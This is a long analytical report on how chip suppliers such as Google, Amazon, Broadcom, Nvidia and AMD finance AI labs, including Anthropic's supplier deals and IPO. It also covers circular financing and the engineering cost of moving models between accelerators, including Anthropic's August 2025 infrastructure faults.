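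The further $20 billion came with two kinds of condition. The first is a set of targets for Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months. These reward revenue growth equally whether Claude runs on TPUs, Trainium chips or GPUs. Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses the targets, which Anthropic says it has historically exceeded.

The other condition concerns "certain third-party compute agreements", meaning contracts between Anthropic and companies other than Google. Anthropic's filing doesn't include the details, but the TPU leases are the most likely candidates, since Google already guarantees Fluidstack's rent for some of the sites where the leased chips will run. If so, part of Google's funding depends on Anthropic's use of Google's chip design, even when another company rents out the chips.

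Under the revenue targets, Anthropic gets money when sales are strong, but Google can withhold it when sales are weak, which is when Anthropic would need it most. Anthropic can use Broadcom's notes even in a weak year, as long as it hasn't defaulted. Google's condition is normal for an investor, though, because few would promise in advance to buy shares in a company whose growth had stopped.

### Amazon's milestones and its older notes

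Amazon's conditions tie Anthropic more closely to its supplier. In April, Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of the same preferred shares and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more in $5 billion steps. Each becomes available when Anthropic reaches a compute-capacity milestone under the two companies' commercial agreements. Faster revenue growth counts only if it leads Anthropic to use more of Amazon's capacity, and moving work to another supplier could delay the next payment.

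The full $15 billion equals about 14% of Anthropic's $110 billion minimum commitment to Amazon, but Amazon gets shares for its money, so this isn't a 14% discount. If Amazon pays roughly the market price, Anthropic gives up shares worth about as much as the cash it receives, and could have raised the same amount from other investors. The milestones would then matter less as an incentive than the minimum commitment, which Anthropic owes whether or not it ever asks for the $15 billion.

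The milestones also depend partly on Amazon. Anthropic can't use capacity that Amazon hasn't built, so a late data centre might delay Amazon's investment as well as the chips.

Amazon first invested by buying $8.0 billion of convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, a figure Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's quarterly report. The notes were supposed to turn into shares, but $6.2 billion remained as interest-free loans in October 2026 because converting them would have taken Amazon above a 12% ownership cap.

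At maturity, Anthropic can repay these loans in cash, or Amazon can choose to set them off against money it owes Anthropic. It owes this money because many customers buy Claude through their Amazon cloud accounts. For example, if a $2 billion loan falls due while Amazon owes Anthropic $3 billion under their commercial agreements, Amazon can cancel the loan and pay only $1 billion. If Anthropic became insolvent, this right would generally put Amazon ahead of lenders who had to file a claim and wait.

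The flows are large enough to make the right useful. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 came through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is roughly $14.6 billion.

Set-off protects Amazon if Anthropic fails, but as long as Anthropic's shares are valuable, Amazon has no reason to want repayment. If all its notes converted, Amazon would receive about 1.54 billion more shares, worth roughly $128 billion at the public offering price, or about twenty times the $6.2 billion of old loans.

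When a company's shares rise in value, so does any note that converts into a fixed number of them, and accounting rules can treat the increase as a loss to the company that issued the note. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, traces Anthropic's loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 to this revaluation. Anthropic's cash flow in the same period was positive, at $3.9 billion.

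### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic completed its initial public offering on November 20, 2026, at $83 a share. It received about $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026), more than the $81.3 billion first reported, because the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares. On the same day, it privately sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price to Google, Broadcom, AMD, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC.

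Some of that private money had already been conditionally promised. Google's purchase came to about $10 billion, and the March agreement reduced what Anthropic could request later by the same amount. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes this as turning a conditional promise into cash. Google could no longer defer the $10 billion if revenue disappointed, and Anthropic had half of its reserve left.

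Amazon bought nothing in the private sale. When Anthropic went public, some of Amazon's older notes converted into shares, but others did not because Amazon chose not to waive its ownership cap. It can still waive the cap later, or make room under it by selling shares. Under the share terms in Anthropic's November 17 amendment, shares sold to an unaffiliated buyer would generally gain a vote. Amazon now receives shares directly when Anthropic draws one of the $5 billion steps, and any amount over the cap stays an interest-free note.

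Broadcom had no notes to convert, since Anthropic had not planned to issue any before the offering. Broadcom did buy about $1 billion of shares, which made it a part-owner of Anthropic, whose chip debts it supports.

| Supplier | Share purchases and notes before the offering | Bought at the offering | Still available to Anthropic | What unlocks the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $23 billion (Lichtenberg) | About $10 billion | Up to $10 billion in cash | Revenue growth, and terms in certain third-party compute agreements |
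| Amazon | About $18 billion (Lichtenberg) | Nothing | Up to $15 billion in cash | Taking up more of Amazon's capacity |
| Broadcom | None reported (Zinner) | About $1 billion | Up to $42 billion in notes, never in cash | Rent falling due on leased TPUs |

Amazon's $18 billion, also reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), exceeds the total of the early notes and the April purchase by $5 billion. The October filing still listed all $15 billion of the milestone money as available, so Amazon probably paid the extra $5 billion through Anthropic's large funding round in May.

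The offering made Anthropic much less reliant on its suppliers' financing. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees. Together with its cash and investments at the end of September, that comes to about $249 billion, roughly ten times the $25 billion that Google and Amazon still have on offer. The total would also nearly cover the $260 billion shortfall that Anthropic would face by the end of 2030 if its revenue stayed flat. In 2023, when Anthropic was small and few investors could write a cheque of several billion dollars, the chips it could afford to use may well have depended on a supplier's money. In December 2026, it could pay its bills for the coming year several times over without the remaining $25 billion.

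Anthropic would find it harder to do without Broadcom's other help, its support for the debt that finances the equipment. Lenders would look closely at who backs the equipment before lending $63 billion against a lease to a single young company, so Broadcom's support probably made the debt cheaper or larger than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic benefits through its rent, even if it never issues a note itself.

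### Conflicts of interest and the case for the deals

Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's roles as both hardware supplier and financing partner create "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing power. It also warned more broadly about Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and called the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

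Broadcom's interests could diverge from Anthropic's in several ways. Broadcom gains when its hardware costs more, and a higher rent would also use up the $42 billion sooner. If Anthropic got into difficulty, Broadcom might want its money back as a lender but continued orders as a chip maker. Broadcom also designs chips with Google and OpenAI, which both compete with Anthropic. The wording of a prospectus is weak evidence of a problem on its own, because companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

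Zinner rightly cautions that although the contracts give suppliers rights over financing and unpaid rent, this doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

The companies defend the deals mainly on grounds of scale. In its May announcement, Anthropic argued that such relationships would help it "scale our compute reliably at the pace our customers need". Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, presented the $63 billion transaction as proof that capital is available to finance growing demand for compute. The economic argument is reasonable, because Broadcom knows better than any bank how quickly its chips wear out or become obsolete and can therefore take on the risk that they lose value more cheaply. Leasing also lets Anthropic spread the cost over the years in which it earns money from the chips.

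The shares also give suppliers a reason to treat Anthropic well. At the offering price, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Each stake is worth more than the minimum Anthropic must pay that company for computing capacity over the whole contract. A supplier that damaged Anthropic by overcharging it or delaying its chips could lose more on its shares than it gained on the contract. This argument is fairly strong for Amazon and Google but weak for Broadcom, whose $1 billion of shares is very small compared with a $125.2 billion lease.

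Broadcom's motive is clearer from its sales. Reuters reported that Anthropic should become Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027. Broadcom projects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips that year and $230 billion in 2028. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, thinks Broadcom had little choice, because Nvidia was already using its finances to support its customers and Broadcom was "having to follow suit". Dina (2026) makes the same comparison with Nvidia in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*.

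Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co, who worries about the concentration, told Reuters that the financing depends on two companies earning enough revenue to support it. Broadcom's separate exposures also all depend on Anthropic's revenue. If that revenue fell far short, Broadcom could receive notes instead of rent, have to cover the lenders' losses on used TPUs and need a new largest customer, all in the same year.

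## How Nvidia and AMD invest in the companies that buy their chips

Nvidia began financing its customers before Broadcom did and does so on a much larger scale. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* that Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 25, 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026) lists only $17.5 billion of investments in private companies and infrastructure funds for the whole financial year ending in January 2026.

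Nvidia and its rival AMD have bought shares in labs, promised to rent capacity that neoclouds can't sell, guaranteed leases and, in AMD's case, given customers the right to AMD shares. Critics call such deals circular financing because the supplier's money can return to it as sales, either directly or through a cloud provider. The risk to the supplier depends heavily on the form of the deal.

### Nvidia and OpenAI

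In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent, a statement of plans that usually binds neither side. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had told analysts a month earlier that Nvidia sold about $35 billion of equipment for a one-gigawatt data centre. At $10 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia would have invested about 29 cents in OpenAI shares for every dollar of equipment it sold.

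The companies never carried out that plan. In February 2026, Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round, alongside Amazon and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The announcement no longer linked Nvidia's payments to gigawatts, although OpenAI also said it would use five gigawatts of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems. Huang said in March that Nvidia would probably not invest the full $100 billion, because OpenAI was preparing to go public.

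In August 2026, Nvidia also guaranteed up to $105 billion to support the land, power and buildings for PORTS-Pike, a campus that the SoftBank-backed developer SB Energy is building in Ohio. OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts of it for 20 years. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) explains that the guarantee protects the value of the data centres and doesn't cover OpenAI's rent. It therefore resembles the promise Broadcom made to the lenders behind Anthropic's TPUs, except that buildings usually hold their value much longer than chips.

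The guarantee takes effect in phases, as parts of the campus become ready for use. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, expects the first phase in the financial year that starts in early 2028, according to Jon Peddie Research. Nvidia's exposure then shrinks as OpenAI makes its lease payments. Kress said in November that the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way.

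In exchange, OpenAI promised that the campus would use only Nvidia equipment, though Kress mentioned "limited exceptions", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Based on Huang's 2025 estimate, the first set of equipment for 4.25 gigawatts would bring Nvidia about $150 billion in sales. OpenAI will probably replace its chips several times over a 20-year lease, so the guarantee could be worth far more to Nvidia than that first order.

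The $30 billion investment and the $105 billion guarantee add up to more than the original $100 billion, but Nvidia is certain to spend only the $30 billion. It pays under the guarantee only if the leases fail and the buildings are worth too little to cover the loss.

### Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic

In the three-way deal of November 18, 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of capacity, running on Nvidia chips, from Microsoft's Azure cloud, so its spending reaches Nvidia through Microsoft. Anthropic could also contract for up to a gigawatt. Its minimum commitment to Microsoft has since risen to $44.9 billion. Nvidia and Anthropic also agreed to adapt Claude to Nvidia's chips and to consider Anthropic's needs in future chip designs.

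Money flows from Nvidia to Anthropic, then to Microsoft as Anthropic uses its computing capacity, and back to Nvidia. But Microsoft has to buy the chips before Anthropic can pay to use them, and Microsoft can fund that purchase from its own profits. If Microsoft built the full gigawatt, Nvidia could expect about $35 billion in sales, three and a half times its maximum investment in Anthropic. Most of that money would come from Microsoft and, eventually, from Anthropic's customers.

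Nvidia also had a strategic reason to invest, because the deal gave it a closer relationship with a lab that was planning to do much of its future computing on TPUs and Trainium.

### Nvidia and the neoclouds

Neoclouds need more help than Microsoft does, because they borrow heavily to buy GPUs and have few other assets. CoreWeave, one of the largest, disclosed in September 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to buy, until April 2032, any capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell to other customers. The agreement had an initial value of $6.3 billion. Nvidia, which is also CoreWeave's main chip supplier, already owned shares in the company and bought $2 billion more in January 2026.

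Such a promise reassures lenders, because Nvidia will pay for the capacity even if the neocloud finds no customers. It costs Nvidia nothing if business is good, but if demand drops, Nvidia has to rent back its own chips just as sales of new ones suffer. Hudson Labs, which analyses company filings, flagged these agreements, along with arrangements to share revenue with neoclouds, as a new business model in Nvidia's filing for the July quarter.

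The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compared Nvidia to "something of a central bank" for the companies that expand its market. Dina (2026) explains in *Huang* that the $170 billion total consists of up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other support for data centres and more than $7 billion of direct investment in AI cloud companies. The headline overstates what the neoclouds received, because well over half of the total is the Ohio guarantee, which supports a campus for OpenAI.

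The table compares Hudson Labs' figures for July with those Nvidia gave in November for the quarter ended October 25. The "other guarantees" for October are Nvidia's total of $118 billion minus the Ohio cap.

| Nvidia's holdings and commitments | July 26, 2026 | October 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in private companies and infrastructure financiers | $99 billion | No comparable figure |
| Guarantee for the Ohio campus, at its maximum | $105 billion (signed in August) | $105 billion |
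| Other guarantees, at their maximum | $3.5 billion | About $13 billion |
| Commitments to buy cloud capacity | $29 billion | $32 billion |
| Commitments to Nvidia's own suppliers | $279 billion | $390 billion |

The other guarantees nearly quadrupled in a quarter, but Nvidia had paid nothing under any guarantee by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The last three October rows and the Ohio guarantee add up to $540 billion, which Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) gives as "total commitments to suppliers and customers". Nearly three quarters of that is Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers, which are not customer financing.

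Firmus, an Australian neocloud, shows how Nvidia can invest in a customer when other investors are reluctant. It tried to raise up to $5.5 billion on the stock market at a valuation of about $30 billion, but withdrew the offering in October 2026 after failing to attract enough global investors. The Information then reported that Nvidia, already a shareholder, was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. John Pearce, head of investments at a large Australian pension fund, said Firmus had "a compelling story" but not "a compelling valuation". If Nvidia paid a price that independent investors had rejected, its investment would look more like a subsidy for a customer.

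### AMD's warrants and its deal with Anthropic

AMD has much less cash than Nvidia and has offered its own shares instead. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD GPUs, and AMD gave it a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for one cent each.

OpenAI earns its warrant for AMD shares in stages. The first portion becomes available with the first gigawatt of AMD chips, which the companies planned for the second half of 2026, and the rest as OpenAI's purchases grow towards six gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach rising targets, the last of which is $600. Meta got a similar warrant when it agreed in February 2026 to buy up to six gigawatts of AMD chips.

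AMD's shares rose 24% to about $204 on the day of the OpenAI announcement. At that price, the full warrant would be worth about $33 billion, or $5.4 billion per gigawatt. At $600 a share, it would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI could sell the shares to pay for AMD's chips, so stock-market investors would cover part of its bill. AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost because they each end up owning a smaller share of the company. But they gained at first, as AMD's market value rose by about $63 billion on the day of the announcement, nearly twice what the full warrant was then worth.

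The warrant is in effect a discount on the chips, and US accounting rules generally treat it as one. AMD has to deduct the warrant's value from its revenue, using the value estimated on the grant date. If the shares rise sharply afterwards, OpenAI's real discount is much larger than the one in AMD's accounts.

Like Nvidia, AMD has agreed to invest in a company that will buy its chips. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) describes an agreement of July 22, 2026, under which AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic will install AMD's MI450 chips in racks of 72, starting in the first half of 2027, and AMD will use Claude to help develop the software for its chips.

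AMD's investment comes to at most $2.5 billion per gigawatt if Anthropic takes the full two gigawatts. Nvidia offered $10 billion per gigawatt in its OpenAI letter and in the three-way deal. Anthropic probably needed less from AMD because its revenue was growing quickly by July 2026 and many other investors wanted its shares.

### A worked example of circular financing

Suppose a chip supplier invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends 60% of the money on the supplier's chips. The supplier reports $6 billion of revenue. At a gross margin of 75%, about the same as Nvidia's, the chips cost $1.5 billion to make, so the supplier reports a gross profit of $4.5 billion. It has paid out $11.5 billion for the shares and chips and received $6 billion, so it has $5.5 billion less cash than before and owns shares that it bought for $10 billion.

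In general, for an investment I, a share s spent on the supplier's chips and a gross margin m:

net cash paid = I × (1 − s × m)

If the lab spends the whole investment on the supplier's chips, the supplier pays only $2.5 billion net for its $10 billion of shares. A company with very high margins can therefore afford such deals more easily than a bank or an ordinary investor.

The supplier's accounts look good at first because it records the $4.5 billion as gross profit immediately but the $10 billion investment as an asset. The investment reduces profit only if the supplier later has to write down the shares. The $10 billion also appears under investing in the cash-flow statement, so cash flow from operations looks strong even though the supplier has paid out more than it received overall.

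How misleading this is depends on whether the lab could have raised $10 billion elsewhere and would have bought the same chips. If so, the revenue reflects real demand, and the supplier has also made an investment. If nobody else would have funded the lab, the $6 billion of sales mainly reflects the supplier's willingness to spend its own money.

Supplier financing is normal in many industries. A car maker that lends to its buyers makes real sales, because most buyers repay the loans from their wages. In the late 1990s, telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent made similar loans to new phone companies. Many of those companies never earned enough from their own customers to repay them, and the equipment makers lost both the loans and the future orders. AI labs can repay their investors only if people and businesses keep paying to use their models.

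A supplier can also hide a discount in the price it pays for shares. If the shares in the example were worth only $7 billion, the supplier overpaid by $3 billion, and the lab in effect got its $6 billion of chips at half price. Accounting rules would require the supplier to subtract the $3 billion from its revenue, but the value of a private company's shares is hard to check. Nvidia's purchase of Anthropic shares at the public offering doesn't raise this concern, because Nvidia paid the same price as other investors.

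### How much of Nvidia's demand could be circular

The $58.1 billion Nvidia spent on shares equals about 20% of its revenue for the nine months to October 25, which was $293.7 billion. That revenue total combines $81.6 billion for the first quarter, from Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), with the figures for the next two quarters in Blackwood's *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (2026).

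Circular investment could explain a large part of Nvidia's growth, but not most of it. Even if every dollar of the $58.1 billion came back as chip sales that would not otherwise have happened, Nvidia's revenue without those sales would have been about $236 billion. That is still 59% more than in the same months of 2025, compared with the actual increase of 99%.

The effect on sales could exceed the $58.1 billion in this calculation, because a dollar of equity can support more than a dollar of chip purchases. A neocloud with new capital from Nvidia can borrow several times as much from banks, and a guarantee can bring in loans without Nvidia spending any cash. But some of the money went to companies that buy few chips or none.

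The investments look much larger when compared with Nvidia's sales to the labs. EconoTimes reports that Kress estimated the major frontier labs would contribute about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2026. That comes to roughly $40 billion over the nine months, about the same as the $40 billion Nvidia agreed to invest in OpenAI and Anthropic. The investments would look smaller by comparison if Kress's 15% excluded chips that labs rent from cloud providers.

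Nvidia's main reply is that demand exceeds supply. In response to talk of an AI bubble, Huang argued that lower costs and higher revenue had paid for the move from conventional processors to GPUs and for the switch to generative AI, according to Fortune (2026). He described AI agents as a new source of demand that would need further investment. In August 2026, Nvidia (2026) published his view that the buildout had depended on a single lab a year earlier and was now supported by several.

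Much of Nvidia's revenue comes from companies that don't need its investment. Hyperscale customers, the largest cloud and internet companies, accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia said it expected the five largest of these companies to make capital investments of nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027.

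Nvidia also points to the cloud industry's backlog of signed orders, which it put at more than $2 trillion in August and $2.5 trillion in November. This is weaker evidence, because the backlog includes the labs' own commitments to buy computing. OpenAI's announced deals with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, together with Anthropic's three minimum cloud commitments, add up to about $1 trillion. If the $2.5 trillion covers all these contracts, these two labs, which Nvidia helps to finance, could account for up to 40% of it.

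The high prices Anthropic paid for short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026 are better evidence of real demand, since Nvidia was probably the source of little of Anthropic's revenue. But a shortage in 2026 doesn't mean customers will want all the capacity due in 2028.

Critics also worry that financing keeps rival chips out. The clearest example is the Ohio campus, where OpenAI can't freely install AMD's chips or the ones it is designing with Broadcom. But the restriction applies only to that site, and OpenAI has announced 16 gigawatts of AMD and Broadcom capacity elsewhere. Anthropic signed with AMD eight months after agreeing to take Nvidia's money. So far, Nvidia's investments have not given it exclusive customers, although AMD's generous warrants suggest that a challenger has to offer customers a lot to win large orders. Competition authorities have opened inquiries into Nvidia's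 conduct.

### What happens if demand falls

James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed". If AI spending fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips and its shares in AI companies would lose value. The same downturn would also make Nvidia pay on its guarantees and its promises to buy unsold capacity.

Nvidia could survive very large losses on these deals. Its $99 billion of private holdings, $118 billion of guarantees and $32 billion of cloud commitments add up to $249 billion, a little less than four times its net income of $65.3 billion in the October quarter. A total loss is very unlikely, since Nvidia would receive usable capacity for the $32 billion and the Ohio guarantee won't start to take effect until 2028 at the earliest. In a slump, however, Nvidia's earnings would also be falling, and it has promised its own suppliers another $390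 billion. Those orders are probably a greater danger than its customer financing.

The neoclouds and their lenders have much less room for error. The Bank of England warned in its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* that AI companies' growing links with credit markets and with one another could turn a fall in share prices into losses on loans. The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2026 that even a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with tighter lending, could reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. Both warnings came before Nvidia's Ohio guarantee and most of its 2026 investments.

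AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5% on November 5, and that a leading index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in the two months to the end of November. Reuters listed worries about financing and the returns on AI spending among the causes. Nvidia's market value was $3.7 trillion on November 18, down from a peak of more than $5 trillion, but some of that fall followed Huang's resignation on November 12 over a personal scandal.

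Nvidia's sales showed no sign of a similar decline. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that Kress, by then also interim chief executive, raised the growth forecast for the next financial year from 70% to 75%. Nvidia's holdings made a net gain of $1.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, despite a $1 billion loss on private investments. Any losses from the November fall will first appear in the accounts for the quarter that ends in January 2027.

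## What it takes to move a model from one kind of chip to another

Investments and guarantees give a lab financial reasons to stay with a chip supplier. The lab also has technical reasons to stay, because software tuned for one accelerator may run slowly or incorrectly on another, or not run at all. The switching cost is the money and time a move takes, plus the performance lost.

Moving a model's weights is the easy part, since they are only numbers in a file. Most of the work is in adapting the software that runs the model's calculations on the chip.

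### From the model's code down to the chip

| Layer | Nvidia GPU | AMD GPU | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, JAX | PyTorch, JAX | JAX, PyTorch | PyTorch, JAX |
| Compiler | PyTorch's Inductor, XLA | PyTorch's Inductor, XLA | XLA | Neuron |
| Kernel language | CUDA, Triton | HIP, Triton | Pallas | NKI |
| Fast network | Switches in a rack of 72 | Switches in a rack of 72 (MI450) | Grid of up to 9,216 chips (Ironwood) | Links in a server of 64 (Trainium2) |

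Engineers write a model in a framework, a library of operations on large arrays of numbers. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) started PyTorch, the most widely used framework, and Google developed JAX. An instruction such as "multiply these two arrays" isn't specific to one chip, so most of the code carries over. Engineers have to change the places where the code specifies a device or calls one of Nvidia's libraries directly. If they also switch from PyTorch to JAX, they have to rewrite all of the model's code.

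A compiler turns the description into instructions for one type of chip. It also merges steps so that the chip reads and writes memory less often. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026), an account of Google's new PyTorch software for TPUs, reports that automatically merging steps makes programs at least 50% faster than running the steps one at a time, and sometimes more than twice as fast.

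The lab can use an existing compiler for the new chip, but it may have to reorganise its code to suit that compiler. XLA, for example, works best when the size of every array is fixed in advance, and a prompt of a new length can force it to compile the program again. Engineers often avoid this by padding prompts to a few standard lengths. If they pad a prompt of 1,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2,048, 46% of the positions the chip processes are padding.

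Kernels are small programs for single operations, and engineers tune the important ones by hand. Nvidia introduced its CUDA programming platform in 2007 and has since built a large collection of libraries for it. AMD's HIP language resembles CUDA so closely that tools can translate much of the code automatically. Triton, a language from OpenAI, works on both companies' GPUs. Google's Pallas and Amazon's NKI are for chips designed very differently from GPUs, so moving a CUDA kernel to either usually means writing a new one.

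A kernel can matter a lot for attention, the operation in which a model compares tokens with one another. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the full table of comparisons has 10 billion entries. At two bytes each, that is 20 gigabytes, and the model needs many such tables. A good kernel avoids storing any whole table by calculating it in small blocks inside the chip's fastest memory, and the best block size depends on the chip.

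Engineers often have to rewrite kernels even when their lab stays with the same chip supplier. In *FlashAttention-3*, Shah and colleagues (2024) found that the previous version of a leading attention kernel used only 35% of the capacity of Nvidia's H100, while their new version used up to 75%. Switching suppliers therefore adds only the work beyond what the lab would have to do anyway for its current supplier's next chip.

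Differences in number formats and rounding make a ported model harder to check. Models often use bf16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant decimal digits, while the 32-bit format fp32 has about seven. Newer chips can also calculate with eight-bit or four-bit numbers, but not always in the same formats. Nvidia has its own four-bit format, for instance, and engineers would have to convert a model that uses it and retest it to run it on a chip that doesn't support that format. Even when the formats match, two chips may add the same products in a different order and round to slightly different totals. A ported model therefore rarely reproduces the original's output exactly, and engineers have to judge whether a small discrepancy is harmless.

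The network affects how engineers divide a model among chips. In Nvidia's current racks, any GPU can reach any of the other 71 through a switch. A TPU connects directly to its neighbours in a grid whose opposite edges are joined. In a grid of 4 × 4 × 4 TPUs, the farthest chip is six links away. The grid suits models in which data mostly passes between neighbouring chips, and it can grow much larger than a rack. A model whose parts all constantly exchange data is easier to run on chips connected by a switch.

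Some design choices that affect how efficiently a chip runs a model are built into the model. Basile and colleagues often see models whose attention heads, the units that compare tokens with one another, work with 64 numbers at a time, whereas current TPUs are most efficient at 128 or 256. Engineers can easily choose 128 for a new model, but changing a finished one would require more training, so a lab would probably accept the lower efficiency.

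### Why serving is easier to move than training

A lab that moves a model to new chips can compare the model's answers on the new chips with its answers on the old ones. It can then send 1% of requests to the new chips, and switch back within minutes if something goes wrong. Each copy of the model runs independently, so a fault in one doesn't affect the others.

Training a model on new chips requires more of the software to work correctly than running a finished one does. Because all the chips update the same weights, a small numerical fault can affect everything the model learns afterwards. Engineers may not notice the fault for weeks, and they have no finished model to compare the results with.

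Training also takes much more memory than serving. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Ironwood TPUs served Qwen3.5, a Chinese model with 397 billion weights, in an eight-bit format. That format uses one byte per weight, so three chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each can hold the model. Training typically takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips also store corrections to the weights and running averages of those corrections. Training this model would therefore take 34 chips, not counting the memory needed to process text.

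Labs can nevertheless train large models without Nvidia chips. Google trains Gemini on TPUs, and Anthropic called Amazon its "primary training partner" in October 2025. The best time to change chips is before training a new model, when engineers can still adapt its design and don't have to interrupt a training run.

Serving customers is the easiest work to move, but it accounts for less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill, as Downing reported. Some research and development work could also move. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, and most of the work is generating the attempts, which is much like serving customers. A lab could generate them on one kind of chip and update the weights on another, although rounding differences between the chips can make the training unstable.

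### The faults of August 2025

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of problems it had while running the same models on several kinds of chip. In August 2025, a growing number of users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the problem to three overlapping infrastructure faults. At the time, Anthropic was serving Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, both through its own service and through the Amazon and Google clouds.

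| Fault | Period on Anthropic's own service | Chips | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 to mid-September (Anthropic began rolling out the fix on September 4 and finished by September 16) | Not tied to one type | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2 | TPU | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | No figure |
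| Error in choosing the next token | Late August to September 12 | TPU | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | No figure |

The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the problem much worse. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users repeatedly got poor answers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

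The corrupted output came from an incorrect setting on TPU servers. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer to an English question might contain Thai or Chinese characters.

The error in choosing tokens was the hardest to trace, and part of it lay in Google's compiler, XLA. To write the next token, Claude calculates a probability for each candidate, discards the least likely ones and picks at random from the rest. Anthropic had noticed in December 2024 that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token. The model calculated probabilities in the 16-bit format bf16, but XLA converted some operations to the 32-bit format fp32 to save time. Probabilities of 30.05% and 30.10% are distinct in fp32, but bf16 rounds both to 30.08%. Different parts of the program could therefore rank different tokens first, and the most probable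 one could be dropped.

Anthropic added a workaround for the precision problem. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the problem and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding another fault. The TPU servers used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and it sometimes gave completely wrong results for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the method and whether debugging tools were running. The same code worked correctly on conventional processors. Anthropic switched to a slightly less efficient exact method and worked with Google's engineers on a fix for the compiler.

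Running Claude on several platforms made diagnosis harder because the symptoms and their frequency varied by platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. One customer could have serious trouble while another using the same model on a different platform had none, so the complaints together looked like random variation. Some obstacles had nothing to do with chips. Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

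A lab that used only TPUs could also have had both TPU faults, possibly across all its traffic. Neither fault reached customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google. Using several platforms may therefore have limited the damage, though it slowed the diagnosis. It also creates permanent extra work, because Anthropic has to test every infrastructure change on every platform and configuration.

### Anthropic's software for several kinds of chip

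Anthropic describes in its stock-market filing a "proprietary orchestration layer" that spreads work across Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. Forlini reports that the company says this layer took "years of significant investment to build", keeps costs down and reduces dependence on any one supplier.

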